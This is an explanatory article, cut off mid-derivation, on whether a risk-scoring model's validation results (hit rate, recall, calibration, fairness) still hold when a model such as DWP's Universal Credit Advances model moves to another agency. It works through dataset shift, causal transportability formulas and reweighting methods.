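# What validation still guarantees when an AI model moves from one public agency to another

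## What validation in one agency establishes

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate, based on the records of a case, of how likely some outcome is, such as that a benefit recipient has been overpaid or that a defendant will miss a court date. Public agencies use risk scores to decide which cases their staff look at first. Before relying on a model, an agency normally tests it on past cases whose outcomes it already knows, and this test is what people usually mean by validation. A proper test can take years of data, so an agency has a reason to adopt both a model that worked elsewhere and its test results.

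A model validated in one agency will run in another, but the test results may not hold there. The source agency is the one that ran the test, and the target agency is the one that wants to reuse the model. A guarantee is one specific claim that the test supports, such as "staff confirm 44% of the cases the model flags". Some guarantees hold up better than others after a move, depending on how each number is produced.

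### From a case record to a decision

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that illustrates the whole chain from data to decision. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment, and some of those requests are fraudulent. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model uses real-time data from the claim to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold count as high risk and go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the score or know that the model picked the case. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests to guard against reviewers' bias.

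What happens to a flagged person varies a lot. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, describes UK councils where a high score means that claimants must produce original documents instead of copies, and can lead to follow-up calls and home visits. DWP distinguishes reviewing a request from investigating a person. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said that the department does not use machine-learning models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. For an honest applicant, a wrong flag on a DWP advance typically means a day's delay. The same error rate would be much more serious in a council that sends inspectors to claimants' homes.

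### The held-out test

A model learns from old cases and will do well on them whether or not it has learned anything that holds for new ones. The standard remedy is to set some cases aside for testing. KiDeuk Kim (2017), in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Validation of Risk Assessment Tools*, describes the simplest version. A developer with records of 1,000 past pretrial defendants picks 500 at random, builds the model on them, and then compares its predictions for the other 500 with what those defendants did. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that performance often appears excellent in the development data but much lower in a separate dataset, even one from the same population.

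Medical statisticians call the 500/500 design internal validation because both halves come from one population. External validation uses people from another place or a later time. An internal test can reveal overfitting, where a model fits quirks of its training cases, but it can't reveal differences between two agencies because a random split is designed to make the halves alike.

### What the test measures

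Suppose Agency A pays a benefit to 10,000 people and has paid 1,000 of them too much. Its base rate, the share of all cases with the outcome, is 10%. The agency runs its model and gets these counts:

| | Overpaid | Not overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 900 | 1,600 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,100 | 8,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of overpaid people whom the model flags: 700 of 1,000, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of correctly paid people whom it flags, 900 of 9,000, or 10%. People often misread that second figure as "10% of flags are wrong". In fact 900 of the 1,600 flags are wrong, more than half. The hit rate (also precision, or positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who really are overpaid: 700 of 1,600, or 43.75%. The three measures fit together like this:

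$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{base rate}}{\text{recall}\times\text{base rate}+\text{false-positive rate}\times(1-\text{base rate})}=\frac{0.07}{0.07+0.09}$$

The base rate depends on the recipients, so an agency where overpayments are rarer would get a lower hit rate even if recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same.

Agencies often quote the hit rate as a multiple of what random checks would find. For Agency A, that is 43.75% divided by 10%, or about 4.4. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, gives a figure of 2.9 for the department's model. Its comparison sample combines random low-risk requests "in equal proportions" with random high-risk ones. If that meant half and half, the multiple could never exceed 2, because half of the comparison sample would be high-risk requests with the same hit rate as the model's. So the department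 presumably sampled both groups at the same rate, or weighted the sample back to the real mix. A target agency that wanted to compare its own figure with 2.9 would have to find out which method the department used.

Ranking accuracy, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen overpaid person scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly paid one, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table above doesn't give enough information to calculate it. If Agency A kept only the flags, then in 63% of such pairs (0.7 × 0.9) only the overpaid person would have a flag, and in another 34% the two would tie because both or neither had one. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.80. A score with finer gradations would usually rank people somewhat better.

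A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that of 100 people with a predicted risk of 40%, about 40 have the outcome. A model can rank people correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ovarian cancer model with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order, but even a woman at extremely high risk then falls below the threshold for advanced surgery. An agency that reuses a threshold along with a model therefore relies on the model's calibration, which the AUC quoted by the supplier does not measure.

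Equal treatment of groups is harder to define, because groups can be compared on nearly every measure so far, and the comparisons can give different answers. DWP compares flag rates and hit rates. In 2024–25 the model flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but the older group's hit rate was only 0.58 times the younger group's. Non-UK nationals were flagged at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, with a nearly identical hit rate (0.97 times). The result for nationality is fair if fairness means equal hit rates, but not if it means equal rates of needless review, because non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely to be flagged and then cleared by the reviewer. DWP treated both mismatches between flag rates and hit rates as grounds for retraining the model.

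Inspecting the inputs doesn't settle the matter either. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model after DWP showed it that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor, according to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). That assurance and the 2.27 figure can both be correct, because other claim details can correlate with nationality.

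No accuracy figure establishes that using a model does some good, though people also read this guarantee into a validation. In the 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues insist that no AUC is high enough to make a model useful by itself, because usefulness depends on the consequences of its errors. Agency A can at least calculate whether using its model is worthwhile. If finding an overpayment is worth 1 after paying for the review, and a needless review costs *w*, then using the model yields 700 − 900*w*, reviewing nobody yields 0, and reviewing everybody yields 1,000 − 9,000*w*. The model beats both alternatives only if *w* is between 1/27 and 7/9. Below that range the agency should review everybody, and above it the agency should review nobody.

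The Advances model's accuracy does not establish its financial benefit. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter that puts the direct savings at under £5m over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP says its wider controls have had a considerably larger indirect effect. The cost of building and maintaining the model is unknown, so nobody outside the department can tell whether a model 2.9 times better than random has saved more than it cost.

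### A result belongs to one combination

Each of these numbers applies to a particular population, set of input records, recorded outcome, threshold, review process and period. DWP's 2.9, for instance, concerns advance requests between April 2024 and March 2025, scored from claim data at an unpublished threshold and judged by staff who did not know where the referrals came from. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call even an external validation a "snapshot", and their examples suggest that this caution matters in practice.

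Input records can carry traces of the institution that made them. In one study, researchers trained a model to predict hip fractures from X-rays, and it achieved an AUC of 0.78 on held-out images. When they compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and hospital process variables, such as scanner model and order priority, the AUC fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent skill reflected who the patients were and how the hospital handled them. An ordinary random split into training and test sets would not have shown this, because the same scanners and ordering habits appear in both sets.

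A model's predictions can become less accurate over time even if the model isn't moved. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, had an average predicted risk of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, mortality had fallen to 2.8%, while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only ranking accuracy would have missed the widening gap between predicted and actual mortality.

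Validation also relies on the recorded outcome, which can differ from what happened. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of tools that are supposed to predict reoffending but learn from re-arrests, which also depend on whom the police arrest. In DWP's assessment, a flag counts as "correct" if a staff member then declined to pay the request. That is a sensible measure, but it reflects staff decisions, and another agency's staff might decide differently on the same evidence.

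Many files also contain selective labels, which are outcomes that exist only for the cases an agency chose to investigate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company whose records showed repayment only for applicants the loan officers had approved. The company could use these records to check the model when it rejected applicants the officers had approved, but not when it approved applicants they had rejected.

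Agency A would have the same gap. The table lists 300 overpaid people whom the model missed, but a real agency that reviewed only flagged cases would not know about them. It could calculate the hit rate from its files, but not recall. (Past choices about whom to investigate can distort the recorded outcome in worse ways.) DWP partly closes the gap by sending reviewers a random sample of low-risk requests. Before trusting a recall figure, a target agency would do well to ask whether the source agency did something similar.

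A held-out test also leaves out the human reviewer. D'Amour points out that evaluators can run a model on old cases but can't find out what a particular officer would have decided after seeing the score. The usual validation therefore covers the model alone, although the agency relies on the model and its staff together. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the reoffending tool RisCanvi, acknowledges this limitation in its own results and adds that they may not generalise to jurisdictions with other legal rules and data practices.

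### Kinds of reuse

"We use the same model as Agency A" can describe at least four arrangements, and Agency A's test bears on each of them differently.

In the simplest case, the target agency adopts the same fitted model, copying the formula with all its numerical weights and often the threshold too. The test results then apply to the model the agency will run, and the only question is whether they hold for its cases. Kim warns that, in this arrangement, an agency risks misusing an instrument from elsewhere if the developers built it on a significantly different sample.

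An agency can instead retrain the same design, keeping the list of inputs and the learning method but computing new weights from its own cases. This produces a different formula, which Agency A never tested. Agency A's results still give some reason to think that records of this sort can predict this sort of outcome, but that reason is weaker when the outcome changes. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP went on to pilot similar models for undeclared partners, self-employment, capital and housing. The 2.9 for advances is no evidence about any of them. The same issue arises on a smaller scale when an agency retrains its own model, since each new version needs its own figures. DWP sent one newer assessment of the Advances model to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee with a letter from its Permanent Secretary (2026).

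When a second agency buys the same vendor software, it connects different data feeds, turns on different rules and sets its own threshold, so the two installations may have little in common beyond the name. The second agency cannot tell which test results are relevant until the vendor discloses whether all customers share the same model weights or each has its own.

A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, differs from the other cases because nobody has fitted it to either agency's outcomes. Agency A writes a prompt that tells the model to read a case file and mark it for review if something looks wrong, and Agency B copies the prompt word for word. The files will still differ in their forms, their abbreviations and what caseworkers write down. The supplier may also replace the model without changing the product name, which would make Agency A's own test out of date even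 though neither agency had changed anything. Calibration can't be measured if the model answers only "review" or "don't review". The agency would have to ask for a probability and check it against outcomes.

### How the two agencies can differ

In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) distinguish generalisability from transportability. Generalisability is whether a model keeps its performance in a wider population that contains the original one. Transportability, for a prediction model, is whether it keeps its performance in a population that does not overlap with the original. Their example is a model built on patients in Manchester hospitals. Using it in all UK hospitals is a matter of generalisability, and using it on people who visit a family doctor is a matter of transportability. For benefit agencies,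 a national roll-out that includes Agency A is a matter of generalisability, and the old results still apply to part of the new caseload because it includes the old one. If the model is handed over to a separate Agency B, the old results are not guaranteed to hold for any of the new caseload.

Statisticians describe how Agency B differs using *X* for the inputs, *Y* for the outcome, and $P(Y \mid X)$ for the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out each standard case in one line, with *p* for the old population and *q* for the new.

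Covariate shift changes the data distribution from $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ to $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. The mix of cases changes, but the probability of the outcome given the inputs stays the same. Agency B might have far more self-employed recipients than Agency A, but a self-employed person with a given set of records is equally likely to be overpaid in either agency.

Label shift takes $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ to $p(x \mid y)\,q(y)$. The base rate changes, but people within each outcome group look the same as before. Suppose Agency B skips a check at the application stage, so that twice as many overpayments of the same kinds get through. Its overpaid recipients still resemble Agency A's overpaid recipients, and its other recipients still resemble Agency A's other recipients. $P(Y \mid X)$ changes too, as the table of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows, because any given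 record is more likely to belong to an overpaid person when there are more of them.

Conditional shift is any change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which makes label shift one structured form of it. In the textbook case, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ becomes $p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$. For example, Agency B might count an adult child's earnings as household income where Agency A ignores them. A family at one agency could then be correctly paid while a family with an identical record at the other is overpaid. A model can also perform worse when the agencies' rules are the same. Ploddi and colleagues describe work showing that a different pattern of measurement error in the inputs is enough to cause this, so an agency that records income once a year may have trouble with a model built on monthly figures.

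Agency B can look for a change in *X* before reviewing any cases by comparing its records with Agency A's. That comparison does not reveal a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. To rule out such a change, Agency B needs either its own outcomes or a good argument that the relationship between records and overpayment should be the same in both agencies.

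## Causal conditions for carrying a result to another agency

Anyone who argues that two agencies share the relationship between records and overpayment has to say which parts of the process behind those records are the same in both. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory that makes such arguments precise. They use "transportability" differently from the medical statisticians. For Pearl and Bareinboim, a result is transportable if one can calculate its value in the new population from stated assumptions and available data, even if that value differs from the original.

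Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats, or reasons a result might fail elsewhere, and rarely stated licensing assumptions, the conditions under which it would carry over. Listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption explicitly invites critics to imagine how it could fail, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A target agency does much the same if it warns that local populations may differ but still quotes the source agency's hit rate.

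### Diagrams and interventions

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A function, called a mechanism, sets each variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the diagram. The diagram can be drawn without knowing the function's form. The strong assumptions are about which arrows to leave out. For example, leaving out an arrow from postcode to overpayment means assuming that moving house would not change a person's overpayment if everything else stayed the same. A dashed arc joins two variables that share a hidden cause.

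An intervention, written $do(x)$, replaces the mechanism for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Suppose an agency sends reminder letters to recipients who seem careless. The overpayment rate among people who got a letter, $P(y \mid x)$, may be high because they were already more likely to be overpaid. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the rate the agency would see if it sent everyone the letter, and a randomised trial estimates it directly.

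Pearl and Bareinboim compare two populations by drawing one diagram for both and adding a square node that points at each variable whose mechanism might differ. They call this a selection diagram and the squares selection variables, though "difference node" is easier to remember. Here too, leaving a node out is the strong claim, because it means the variable has the same mechanism in both populations. An analyst cautious enough to put a difference node on every variable would have no grounds for transferring anything.

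### The transport formula

In a hypothetical example, a source agency tests its reminder letter in a randomised trial. Without the letter, 40% of self-employed recipients and 10% of employees end up with an overpayment. The letter halves both rates, a cut of 20 percentage points for the self-employed and 5 for employees. The two groups are equally large, so the average cut is 12.5 points. In the target agency, only 10% of recipients are self-employed.

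Let $X$ be the letter, $Y$ overpayment and $Z$ employment type, with arrows from $X$ and $Z$ to $Y$ and one difference node, pointing at $Z$. An asterisk marks the target agency. In any population, the overall rate is an average over groups:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x))=\sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z \mid do(x))$$

A letter can't change whether its reader was already self-employed, so $P^*(z \mid do(x))=P^*(z)$. The difference node affects overpayment only through employment type. For a recipient of known employment type, it therefore makes no difference which agency the person belongs to, and $P^*(y \mid do(x),z)=P(y \mid do(x),z)$. Substituting both gives the transport formula:

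$$P^*(y \mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y \mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

The first term comes from the source agency's trial and the second from the target agency's caseload statistics. The letter's effect in the target agency is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 points, about half of what the trial found. The target agency didn't need its own trial to calculate this.

The formula holds if both agencies record $Z$, if $Z$ is settled before the letter goes out, and if $Z$ blocks every route from a difference node to the outcome. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) adds overlap, the condition that every type of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial. If the source agency had no self-employed recipients, it would have no figure for them. The agencies can differ in who normally gets letters, because randomisation overrides that difference.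 *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) offers a reweighting method for the calculation that needs only summary statistics from the target.

Reweighting by the wrong variable can make the answer worse. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the result of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people's language skills differ. If language skills are only a proxy for age, which was not recorded in either city, the right correction depends on why the skills differ.

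The letter example shows how large the error can be. Suppose neither agency records employment type, but both record who has an online account. In the source agency, 80% of self-employed recipients and 20% of employed recipients have one, so the letter's effect is 17 points among account holders and 8 among everyone else. If the target agency has the same half-and-half mix of workers but 60% of its employed recipients have accounts, the true effect is still 12.5 points, because having an account does not affect overpayments. Reweighting by account status gives 14.3. If the target agency instead had 10% self-employed recipients and the source agency's sign-up rates, reweighting would give 10.3 when the true effect was 6.5.

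A low share of account holders could mean that few recipients are self-employed or that the website is bad, and the share alone doesn't show which. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal rather than a statistical notion, because identical data can require different formulas.

The weights also change if $Z$ comes after the letter. For example, the letter may work by getting people to log in and correct their details, and the agencies may differ in how readily people do so. The correct weight is then $P^*(z \mid x)$, the log-in rate among the target agency's own letter recipients. Using this weight requires that the target agency has already sent some letters and that no hidden factor influences both who received one and who logged in.

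For more complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that either returns a formula or stops without one. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that when it stops without one, no formula exists. The smallest diagram for which this happens has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden cause of both, and a difference node on the outcome.

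Their proof uses two models that agree on all the available data. In both models, when people in the source population choose for themselves whether to take the treatment, nobody has the outcome. When an experimenter chooses for them, half do. In the target population, where people also choose for themselves, everybody has the outcome. But if someone imposed the treatment on the whole target population, half the people would have the outcome under one model and all of them would under the other. A larger sample of the same data wouldn't help determine which model is right.

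An agency with results from several places can sometimes combine them by taking each term of a formula from a source that shares the relevant mechanism. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) works through a case with ordinary records from one source and experiments from another. This differs from averaging all the results, which Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, compares to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

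### Effects and predictions

The formula transports the effect of an intervention, here the letter, to another agency. A risk score estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of outcome $y$ given features $x$, which can fail to carry over even when an intervention's effect does.

Suppose disorganised people tend to report their income late and also tend to be overpaid, although lateness itself causes no overpayments. At Agency A only disorganised people report late, so lateness is a useful sign of overpayment. Agency B's website crashes every month, so nearly everyone reports late. A model from Agency A will flag all those people, most of whom are organised.

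The only difference node here points at lateness. It does not change the *effect* of lateness, which is zero in both agencies, because an experimenter who sets lateness overrides its usual causes. But a prediction relies on those causes, so the difference can change it. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives a numerical example with the same structure, in which one input and one outcome share a hidden common cause. The outcome's mechanism is identical in the source and the target, but when the input is present, the outcome's probability is about 6% in the source and 34% in the target.

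Agency B has to show that overpayments come about in the same way as at Agency A. It also has to ask how each of the model's inputs comes about, at least where something unrecorded may influence both the input and the overpayment.

### A diagram for benefit fraud

A causal diagram for benefit fraud needs at least four nodes: circumstances, true overpayment, investigation and recorded outcome. One arrow runs from circumstances to true overpayment, because a recipient's work and household, for example, influence whether there is an overpayment. Another runs from circumstances to investigation, because staff or a model use the file to pick cases. Arrows also run from true overpayment and investigation to the recorded outcome, because an overpayment is recorded only if it exists and someone looks for it. Only the recorded outcome is available for validation.

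If the difference node is on circumstances, only the mix of cases changes, which is called covariate shift. The hit rate and recall will change, but Agency B can calculate their new values by reweighting Agency A's results to match its own caseload. This works only if the model's inputs cover the circumstances that matter; otherwise, the online-account problem returns.

When the node is on true overpayment, the same circumstances lead to overpayments at a different rate in each agency, for example because only Agency B counts an adult child's earnings. Agency A's predicted risks, hit rate and recall all depend on the relationship between circumstances and overpayment, so they are no longer transportable. If reviewers in both agencies work alike, the chance that a review catches a real overpayment is still the same, and Agency B can use Agency A's figure to judge how many overpayments its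 own reviews miss.

A node on investigation changes what the files record but not the true risks. Suppose 30% of a group are overpaid and investigators detect every overpayment they look into. An agency that investigates two-thirds of the group at random will record overpayments for 20% of it, and an agency that investigates one-third will record 10%. A model that matched the first agency's files would appear to overstate risk twofold at the second, even though the recipients are alike.

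Testing only on investigated cases works if the files contain everything that guided the choice of cases, but often they don't. If the original agency's investigators followed up tip-offs, their cases were suspicious in ways that the model's inputs don't show. The hit rate among those cases doesn't carry over to an agency that checks people at random.

The last place the node can go is the recorded outcome, where staff at the two agencies reach different decisions on the same evidence. Agency A's model flagged 1,600 people, of whom 700 were overpaid. If Agency B had an identical caseload but its staff confirmed only four in five of the real overpayments, they would record 560 confirmed cases out of 1,600. The hit rate would be 35% instead of 43.75%, even though the model had found just as many overpayments.

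A drop of that size could come from a difference at any of the four nodes, so Agency B can't tell from the drop alone whether to retrain the model or the reviewers. It could test for a difference at the last node separately by asking Agency A's reviewers to decide a sample of Agency B's cases without seeing the original decisions.

### Bounds when there is no exact answer

A quantity is "not transportable" when the assumptions and data don't determine a single value for it, though they may still rule out most values. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) defines a quantity, such as a classifier's error rate, as partially transportable if the source data and the diagram imply an upper bound on it that holds in every target population consistent with both.

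The method finds the ceiling by searching for the set of causal models with the largest error in the target. Each set must reproduce the source data and share a mechanism wherever the diagram has no difference node. When every variable has only a few possible values, a family of simple models covers all the possibilities. For larger problems, the method uses neural networks as the mechanisms.

Their main example has two source populations and one target. The outcome depends on ten yes-or-no causes and on a hidden factor that flips it 20% of the time. A clue, *W*, tracks the hidden factor closely in both sources but is pure noise in the target. Another variable, *Z*, is a consequence of the outcome. It copies the outcome 90% of the time and copies *W* otherwise. The three classifiers make errors at these rates:

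| Classifier uses | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and *W* | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| *Z* only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Choosing by held-out tests in the sources would select the first classifier, which performs close to chance in the target. The classifier that uses only causes is wrong a fifth of the time in every population, because the hidden factor flips the outcome equally often in each. *Z* predicts well because the outcome produces it by the same mechanism in all three populations.

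A symptom can therefore be a better guide than the causes if it arises in the same way in both places. For benefit agencies, a mismatch between declared income and a national tax record could be such a symptom, if both agencies receive the same data and match it in the same way. A caseworker's note that something looks odd is also a symptom, but it depends on the habits of the office. Researchers have used US census records to test whether causal inputs transfer better in real data.

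Jalaldoust and colleagues then searched for the worst possible target. They estimated the first classifier's worst-case error at 90% and the third's at about 5%, but the example's equations allow slightly higher errors. In a target where *W* always pointed the wrong way, the first classifier could be wrong every time, and the third could be wrong in the 10% of cases where *Z* copied *W*. A cautious user would plan for 10%, which is still half the causal classifier's error.

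They got a similar result with images of handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the correct label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. If the link between colour and label could change in the target, three standard training methods had worst-case errors between 65% and 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on grey images had a worst-case error of 25%, and their training method, which minimises the worst-case error, also reached about 25%. They acknowledge that the comparison with the standard methods isn't direct, because only their method was given the diagram.

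A selection diagram marks which mechanisms may differ but not by how much, so an analysis based on it has to allow for extreme changes. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) let the analyst limit the size of the change. They calculate an interval for an intervention's effect that holds for every target within that limit, even without data from the target. The intervals contained the true effect in their tests on synthetic data and an ecological dataset. An agency using this method would have most difficulty defending its choice of limit.

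### Whether an agency can know its diagram

All of this requires a causal diagram, and few benefit agencies will have one. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that saying which mechanisms two populations share takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one of them. Jalaldoust and colleagues admit that needing a graph arguably restricts their method to a narrow class of problems, and that text and images are difficult to reason about causally. Drawing a detailed diagram of what a language model picks up from a case file is probably not feasible. The four-node diagram is coarse enough to apply anyway, with the whole file standing in for circumstances.

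The main reply is that an agency that reuses a test result makes these assumptions whether or not it draws them in a diagram. In an exchange posted as *long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), Bareinboim argued that anyone who accepts a model's assumptions must also accept its conclusions. A critic therefore has to name the assumption that is wrong. If Agency B claims that no difference node points at true overpayment, an official can check that claim against the line about adult children's earnings in both rule books, which isn't possible with a general warning that populations differ.

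An agency can also use data to test some of the assumptions. In the letter example, the source agency's rates imply that 13% of the target agency's recipients would be overpaid without a letter (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10%). If the target agency's rate without a letter is 20%, the agencies differ in something besides employment type, and the estimate of 6.5 points is no longer supported. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) describes a check of this kind, comparing a transported result with observed deaths in the target population.

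The same paper explores a weaker assumption, that only the relative effect carries over. The letter halved overpayments in both groups, and if it also halves them in the target agency, the effect there is 10 points. Anders Huitfeldt and co-authors have suggested that selection diagrams may not help researchers think about effects that vary between people. Pearl (2019), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reached quite different conclusions from the same examples.

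Another check doesn't require a causal graph. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025) think that knowledge of the graph "rarely holds in practice". Their paper, *Transportability without Graphs*, combines a trial in the source agency with ordinary records from the target agency. If the target has already sent some letters, and employment type accounts both for the differences between the agencies and for who got a letter, then letter recipients of the same employment type should have the same overpayment rate in the target's records as in the source's trial. The method estimates the probability that a given set of variables passes this test, and searches for the best set.

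If the rates disagree, the agency can't tell which of the two conditions failed. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) makes the general point that such comparisons jointly test two assumptions, neither of which can be tested alone.

The checks need data from the target, which raises a harder objection. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that econometricians' strategies for extrapolation fall into the "extrapolator's circle" because they require so much knowledge of the target population that the effect could be worked out from the target alone, making the source study redundant.

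Agency B can largely check whether the reminder letter's result carries over without measuring the letter's effect itself. Caseload statistics and a current overpayment rate are easy to get, and neither would reveal the effect of a letter the agency has never sent. This is harder for a risk score. To show that its staff record outcomes as Agency A's do, Agency B has to review some of its own flagged cases and compare the decisions. Once it has reviewed enough of them to be confident, it can calculate its own hit rate directly.

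## Changes in population and base rate, and what can be corrected

Before its staff review any cases, Agency B can run the borrowed model on its own records and count the flags. Suppose both agencies have 10,000 recipients, and the model flags 1,120 (11.2%) at Agency B compared with 1,600 at Agency A. Agency B can calculate a new hit rate from its count and Agency A's old test results, provided it knows why the model flags fewer people.

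Standard calculations can correct for two possible changes between agencies. In covariate shift, the mix of cases differs, but $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of an outcome given a case's features, stays the same. In label shift, the base rate differs, but cases with the same outcome have the same mix of features as before.

### When the mix of cases differs

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, ask when outcomes from the source and inputs from the target are enough to measure a model's error in the target. They give two conditions, which must hold for every type of case *x* that occurs in the target:

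$$f(Y \mid X=x,\ \text{source})=f(Y \mid X=x,\ \text{target})$$

$$\Pr(\text{source} \mid X=x)>0$$

The first is the covariate-shift assumption, and the second is the overlap condition from the reminder-letter trial.

If both hold, Agency B can weight Agency A's cases until they have the same mix as its own:

1. Put both agencies' records in one file and mark where each record came from.
2. Fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts from the inputs which agency a record belongs to.
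3. Give each of Agency A's records the weight $o(x)=\Pr(\text{target} \mid x)/\Pr(\text{source} \mid x)$. This is the inverse of the odds that such a record comes from the source, so statisticians call the method inverse-odds weighting.
4. Multiply the model's error on each of Agency A's test records by the record's weight, add up the results, and divide by the number of Agency B's records.

For squared error, with $g(X)$ as the model's prediction, the estimate is

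$$\widehat{\text{error}}_B=\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in A}\hat{o}(X_i)\,\bigl(Y_i-g(X_i)\bigr)^2$$

Cases that are common at Agency B but rare at Agency A get more weight, and cases that are rare at B but common at A get less. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* computes the same weights with the same kind of logistic regression to adapt models from one hospital site to another.

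The arithmetic is easy if the flag is the only input. The joint file has 1,600 flagged records from Agency A and 1,120 from Agency B, so each flagged record from Agency A gets a weight of 0.7. Each unflagged one gets 8,880/8,400, or about 1.06. The 700 overpaid people the model flagged at Agency A then count as 490, and the 300 it missed count as 317, so Agency B's estimated base rate is about 8.1%. The hit rate stays at 43.75% because every flagged case has the same weight.

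With more inputs, the hit rate would usually change too. Suppose half of Agency A's flags fell on self-employed people, and staff confirmed 60% of those but only 27.5% of the flags on employees, for an overall hit rate of 43.75%. If only 10% of Agency B's flags fall on self-employed people, its hit rate will be 30.75%. The model and $P(Y \mid X)$ are the same, but the average now covers a different mix of people. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable like employment type a prediction error modifier, because the model's average error varies with it.

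Their simulation shows that this can happen even to a model with exactly the right formula. Outcomes varied more widely as *X* increased, and the target population had more cases with a high *X*. The model's mean squared error in the target was 45.8, but the ordinary estimate from source data was 22.5, because the source had fewer of these cases, which no model could predict well. Inverse-odds weighting gave an estimate of 45.8.

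Weighting also worked for a model with the wrong formula, a straight line where the true relationship was a curve. The unweighted estimate of the model's error was 34.5, while the weighted estimate was 66.3, the same as the true error. An agency therefore doesn't need a model with the correct formula to estimate the model's error.

Refitting the model with the same weights doesn't always improve it. In the simulation, refitting reduced the straight line's error in the target from 66.3 to 58.0 but increased the correct model's from 45.8 to 46.2. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study of sepsis prediction in which weighting consistently improved the ranking of patients but did not always improve the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

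The first condition may require more variables than the model uses, because the weighting variables must include anything that affects overpayment and differs between the agencies. The second condition, overlap, can be met with too few cases to give a reliable estimate. If Agency A has ten self-employed pensioners and Agency B has a thousand, each of the ten represents a hundred people, and one unusual file could noticeably change the result.

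### When the base rate differs

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hospital model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. It finds pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients for several months, then in 5% one week in January. Since the model has not changed, the patient population must have. During an outbreak, more people are ill, but a diseased lung looks the same on an X-ray as before. Under this kind of change, called label shift, the hospital can recover the true rate of illness from the model's output.

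The derivation is short. A model reacts to an overpayment only through the inputs. If overpaid recipients have the same distribution of inputs in both agencies, the model must flag the same share of them, so recall carries over. By the same argument, the false-positive rate carries over as well. Agency B's flags come either from overpaid people or from correctly paid ones, so with *b* as its unknown base rate,

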